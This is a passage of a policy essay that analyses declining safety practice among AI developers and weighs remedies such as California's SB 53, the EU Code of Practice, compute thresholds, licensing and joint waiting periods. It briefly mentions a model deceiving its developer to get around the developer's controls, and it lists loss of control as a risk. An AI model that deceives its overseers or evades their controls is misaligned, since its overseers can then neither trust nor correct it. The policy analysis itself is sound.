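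Another difference is that deregulation removed controls on fares and routes but left the FAA in charge of safety. A new airline had to satisfy the agency before it could fly, and it could buy aircraft whose designs the agency had already approved. Barnett and Higgins therefore measured a gap between companies that had all passed the same kind of check. American AI developers faced no such check, which leaves room for a wider gap between careful and careless firms and leaves established developers freer to loosen their practice. The proposed licensing of AI developers would add one, though Moses and Savage pointed out that some large airlines had failed to meet even the FAA's minimum standards.

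Finally, an airline stops endangering passengers when it stops flying. ValuJet suspended its flights under pressure from the FAA about five weeks after the crash, and resumed them only when the agency agreed. Most of the new airlines that Barnett and Higgins studied had gone out of business by 1991, which ended the risk they posed. When a developer of open-weight models closes, however, its models stay in use. Under the decomposition formula, a careless developer's departure would count as an improvement in the industry's average, even though the public would still be exposed to the models it had released.

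## Matching remedies to the source of decline

Drift and entry need different remedies. When a company loosens its precautions because a rival has done so, the remedy is to change incentives so that the company gains less from loosening them. American law has so far dealt mainly with drift.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gave safety frameworks legal force. It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties,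 which go up to $1 million per violation.

A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing but allows only two could therefore be taken to court. The threat is modest, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security and the use of outside assessors. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, and the law sets no minimum. A court could have checked whether xAI met its 50% limit on dishonesty, but the company dropped that limit in June 2026, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it had broken its current promise to weigh all the evidence. The law therefore requires less of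 firms that promise less, which gives every firm a reason to weaken its promises.

There is no sign yet of a rush to weaken commitments. In *Silent Revision*'s sample, 78% of the changes made to existing commitments before the law took effect weakened them, compared with 72% of those made afterwards. Both figures are based on a handful of revisions.

The duty to justify a change also does not give readers a list of what changed. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its promises in version 3.0, but by the stricter of the study's two standards it failed to identify 58 of the 86 material changes. One of them ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that published an account of their revisions did not clearly describe 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The study found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision,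 which made 44 material changes, although the duty to justify had been in force for six months.

*Silent Revision* proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take very little work, because software can mark every difference between two versions, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions. A marked-up copy doesn't show which edits matter, so a company could still hide a serious edit among trivial ones.

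A list of changes can't reveal a lapse in conduct, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters that went unnoticed for eleven months. Auditors with access to internal records might find such a lapse, but SB 53 doesn't require independent audits. An earlier version of the bill would have required them starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

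Auditors also need to be able to publish what they find. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October study to keep information from competitors, which is a reasonable concern. One solution is for auditors to show the full evidence to a regulator and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. An audit against a company's own framework still has the same gap as SB 53, because an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a framework that requires nothing of substance.

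Whistleblower protection helps with drift that only insiders see, such as OpenAI's shortened tests. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to certain colleagues. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester whose only concern is that one week of testing is too short may also struggle to show a specific danger.

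### What the compute threshold catches

Most of SB 53's duties depend on three definitions:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to.
- A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

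The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report with each release, giving details such as the model's languages and intended uses, but faces no fine under the statute if it doesn't. The revenue test is based on the previous year, so a newcomer that grows quickly could release a dangerous model before the full duties apply. The test does count affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid those duties by being a small subsidiary of a rich company.

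The compute test is a bigger problem. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. The table applies this rule to models that brought newcomers near the frontier, using their developers' published figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
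|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | no | no |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | no | no |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes | no |

(The estimates leave out the reinforcement learning that came after the main training run. It would have had to multiply R1's total thirtyfold to reach the threshold.)

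Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with more than 10^26 operations, so it is the only one of these four newcomers' models that would have counted as a frontier model under SB 53. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have trained much larger models since, but R1 shows that a company can come close to the frontier with about a thirtieth of SB 53's compute threshold.

The threshold misses many of the established developers' models too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. One participant in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

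If even one of Anthropic's models is a frontier model, Anthropic is a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. But the duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents apply only to its frontier models, so most of its 2026 releases would then be exempt from those duties. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect reports about any of a frontier developer's foundation models.

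Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the threshold had also left July's break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lower threshold might not have helped, because the statute defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries or damage above $1 billion. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls.

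In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a lower threshold for federal law. The law would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer before it had customers. R1 would still not have been covered, because its training compute was a third of the proposed threshold.

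California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes, because the legislature removed a power for the attorney general to adjust who the law covers. A threshold based on what a model can do would catch an efficient newcomer, but a developer would find out whether the law applied only after training and testing the model. A compute threshold has the advantage that a company can predict its compute use before training, but outsiders usually can't check the figure because developers keep it secret.

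### Setting a minimum for everyone

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a common minimum. Since 2 August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or reach, so it could have included R1.

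The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and in many cases must bring in independent evaluators. Because each company sets its own level, the Code's minimum requirements are stricter about process than about outcome. As *Silent Revision* notes, signatories must also send the EU's AI Office each new version of their framework within five business days, with a changelog. The office can therefore compare the versions itself.

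By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had all signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the Commission's list of signatories. A company that stays out must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

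Licensing would go further, because a developer would need approval before it trained or released a model. Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block a dangerous release. In November, Dario Amodei extended the proposal to cover training inside the company. According to the summary of this plan in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), a government body or licensed testers would examine each frontier model and could stop its training or release.

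Licensing is the most direct remedy for the entry of less cautious developers, since a company with no safety process could not get a licence. It also limits drift if developers have to renew the licence for each new model. But licensing delays even harmless models, and it requires a regulator to judge risks that the companies themselves struggle to measure. For open-weight models, the check has to come before release, because a regulator can't recall them afterwards. American trucking regulators, by contrast, audit a new carrier after it starts operating, which works because they can still take its trucks off the road.

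Rules could therefore require a developer to show, before publishing a model's weights, that the model stays within set limits even after skilled testers have trained away its refusals. SB 53 counts publishing weights as deployment, so a large developer that publishes a frontier model has to report its risk assessments, but the law doesn't specify what results those assessments must reach. Such a requirement would apply to OpenAI's and Meta's open models as much as to DeepSeek's. It would also take models away from independent researchers, and a national rule can't remove a file that a company abroad has already published.

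### Chips, distillation and China

Some American proposals aim to slow Chinese developers rather than make them safer. Export controls limit the advanced chips they can buy. Rules against distillation would bar a company from training its model on a stronger model's outputs. (SB 53's compute definition counts the developer's own training but doesn't mention the compute that went into the stronger model.) Anthropic's June proposal would have developers report distillation attacks to a government agency. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also backs three bills on chips and China.

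These limits affect careful and careless companies alike, because they depend on where a company is based or how it trains its models. They are also more likely to delay newcomers than to exclude them. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version designed to comply with American export rules. The less compute a frontier model needs, the tighter the limits have to be. Participants in the LessWrong discussion similarly concluded from Kaplan's disclosure that a secret project needing only a small computing cluster would be hard to detect under an international agreement that relies on monitoring large ones.

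An agreement with China could deal with the newcomers' conduct directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes coordinating with China on safety while continuing export controls, and it praises a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would help after an accident, but it doesn't require DeepSeek to test its models. China already has binding rules for AI services, which an agreement could extend to dangerous capabilities and published weights. The hard part would be persuading China to tighten its rules while the United States is trying to hold Chinese companies back.

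### Making caution less costly

A regulator that wants to prevent induced loosening could begin with competitor clauses. It could ban them, require developers to announce every use, or set a minimum safety standard that developers must meet regardless of what their competitors do.

SB 53 contains a model for a narrower rule. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the danger from information that people can already find in "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook with the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. The law applies this test only to this definition and doesn't forbid competitor clauses in a framework. Extending the test to frameworks would stop one careless release from lowering the standard for everyone else.

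A ban on such clauses would leave the commercial pressure in place. Google sped up its reviews after ChatGPT's release without relying on any such clause. A company that faces a less careful rival can still shorten a test, and doing so may be sensible if its customers would otherwise leave.

Joint commitments are meant to remove that pressure. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive also called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. The follow-up in November proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies,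 limits on training or releasing models whose safety has not kept pace, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

If every leading company must wait 60 days, none of them falls behind the others by waiting. Acting alone, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much more caution a company will offer when its rivals are bound by the same rule. Parekh reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

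The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a developer eight months behind could keep going. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Repeated waits could use up much of that lead and eventually recreate the pressure the rule was meant to remove.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a version that doesn't need a law. Each company would adopt the same limits on how capable its models may become, and would cross a limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but objected that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning,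 where a model learns much of its skill at coding and science. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still build a far more capable model.

Any joint slowdown also has to let rivals check each other's compliance. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log what it uses its chips for and publish the totals. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. They think companies under pressure could cheat the basic version by mislabelling work, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. The audits would have to cover every company with enough chips to matter, including those that never agreed to slow down.

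Commitments between competitors may also break antitrust law, which forbids companies to agree to restrict what they produce. A conservative newspaper column, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), told the companies to stop seeking an exemption "so you can form a cartel". A law that imposes the same wait on everyone would avoid this problem because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

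### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules, or influence the regulator, to their own advantage. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase to describe Amodei's November plan. Sacks had argued in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the companies may want rules to block new competitors.

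The column that warned of a cartel, which also appeared as The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a precedent. A $50 million licence is a small expense for OpenAI but could be fatal to a new company. Strict licensing might have kept out Anthropic, which was a newcomer in 2021 and went on to publish the first safety framework. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous and wants regulation, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and shouldn't set its pace.

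Sacks is right that a company can slow itself down, and Anthropic has done so. But a company can't slow its rivals, which is why Amodei wants a law. His argument is only as strong as the evidence for induced loosening. If established developers cut their testing because of their own deadlines, each of them could restore it without a law.

The exemptions in Anthropic's proposal would spare start-ups but not a company that is about to challenge the leaders, which is the competitor the leaders would most like to stop. The proposal leaves out companies with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. Supporters of the rules can cite these exemptions. They can also point out that McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently.

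Airline regulation suggests that a licence can test safety without shutting out new firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected existing airlines by deciding whether the public needed another one. After 1978, many new airlines entered the market even though they had to pass the FAA's safety checks. An AI licence could follow the FAA's example if regulators based it on published tests, decided applications by a deadline and gave existing developers no say over who received one. Firms would still have to pay for compliance, but a public testing service could lower the cost for smaller ones.

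Companies can also influence regulation by weakening it. As SB 53 went through the legislature, it lost its independent audit requirement, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Both changes reduced the burden on companies the bill would have covered, and neither kept newcomers out. Concern about regulatory capture should therefore include rules that are too lenient on established developers as well as rules that are too strict on new ones.

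Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected their prospects to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. One dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws such as SB 53. Amodei and Mowshowitz want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. They also want companies to remain liable in court for harm their carelessness causes, even if they complied with every regulation. Liability applies to old and new firms alike, but a small company can't pay for a catastrophe, and a foreign one may be hard to sue.

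### Five remedies against three sources

The ratings in the table are judgements about how each remedy works, since nobody has measured its effect on AI developers.

| Remedy | Within-firm drift | Entry | Induced loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce each firm's framework and list every change | Strong: makes a retreat visible and a broken promise punishable | Weak: a newcomer can write a nearly empty framework | Weak: raises the cost of loosening but leaves the pressure |
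| Outside audit and whistleblower protection | Strong: can find lapses that no document shows | Weak: exposes poor practice but sets no standard | Weak: can show that a rival's launch cut testing, but can't remove the reason |
| Minimum standard, checked before release | Weak if set low, strong if set at the best past practice | Strong: applies whatever a newcomer has promised | Strong: rivals under the same rule can't undercut it |
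| Limits on chips and distillation | None: established American firms keep their access | Weak: delays some newcomers but makes none more careful | Weak: eases pressure from abroad but not between American firms |
| Joint waiting period | Weak: gives time for testing but doesn't ensure it happens | None: developers further behind are exempt | Strong: rivals have to wait as well |

In the earlier example of three firms that each score 60, a remedy aimed at the wrong source of decline has no effect. If a newcomer enters with a score of 20, the average falls to 50. Making the three original firms keep their promises changes nothing, because they never broke them, but a minimum standard of 50 raises the newcomer to 50 and the average to 57.5. If nobody enters and the three firms slip to 50 instead, the same minimum changes nothing, while enforcing their promises restores the average to 60. A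 minimum of 60 works in both cases, because the newcomer and the firms that slipped all score below it.

The wrong remedy can also do harm. If established developers are the main source of decline, keeping newcomers out protects the firms that loosened their practices and excludes competitors that might have been more careful. If newcomers are the main source, stricter enforcement of existing promises burdens the firms that made them, and some of their customers may leave for companies that promised nothing. Treating ordinary drift as induced loosening gives a company an excuse to wait for an agreement before it fixes its own testing. Treating induced loosening as ordinary drift means expecting one company to stay cautious while its competitors do not, which it may not do for long.

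A minimum standard is the only remedy in the table that can be strong against all three sources of decline, but only if regulators set it high, check compliance before release and set a threshold that covers models like R1. It is also the slowest remedy to put in place and the most vulnerable to regulatory capture. Outside audits and whistleblower protection help somewhat against all three sources, and they would produce the dated testing records needed to tell the sources apart. A duty to list changed commitments is weaker against newcomers, but it imposes so little burden that a legislature could adopt it before determining which source is responsible.
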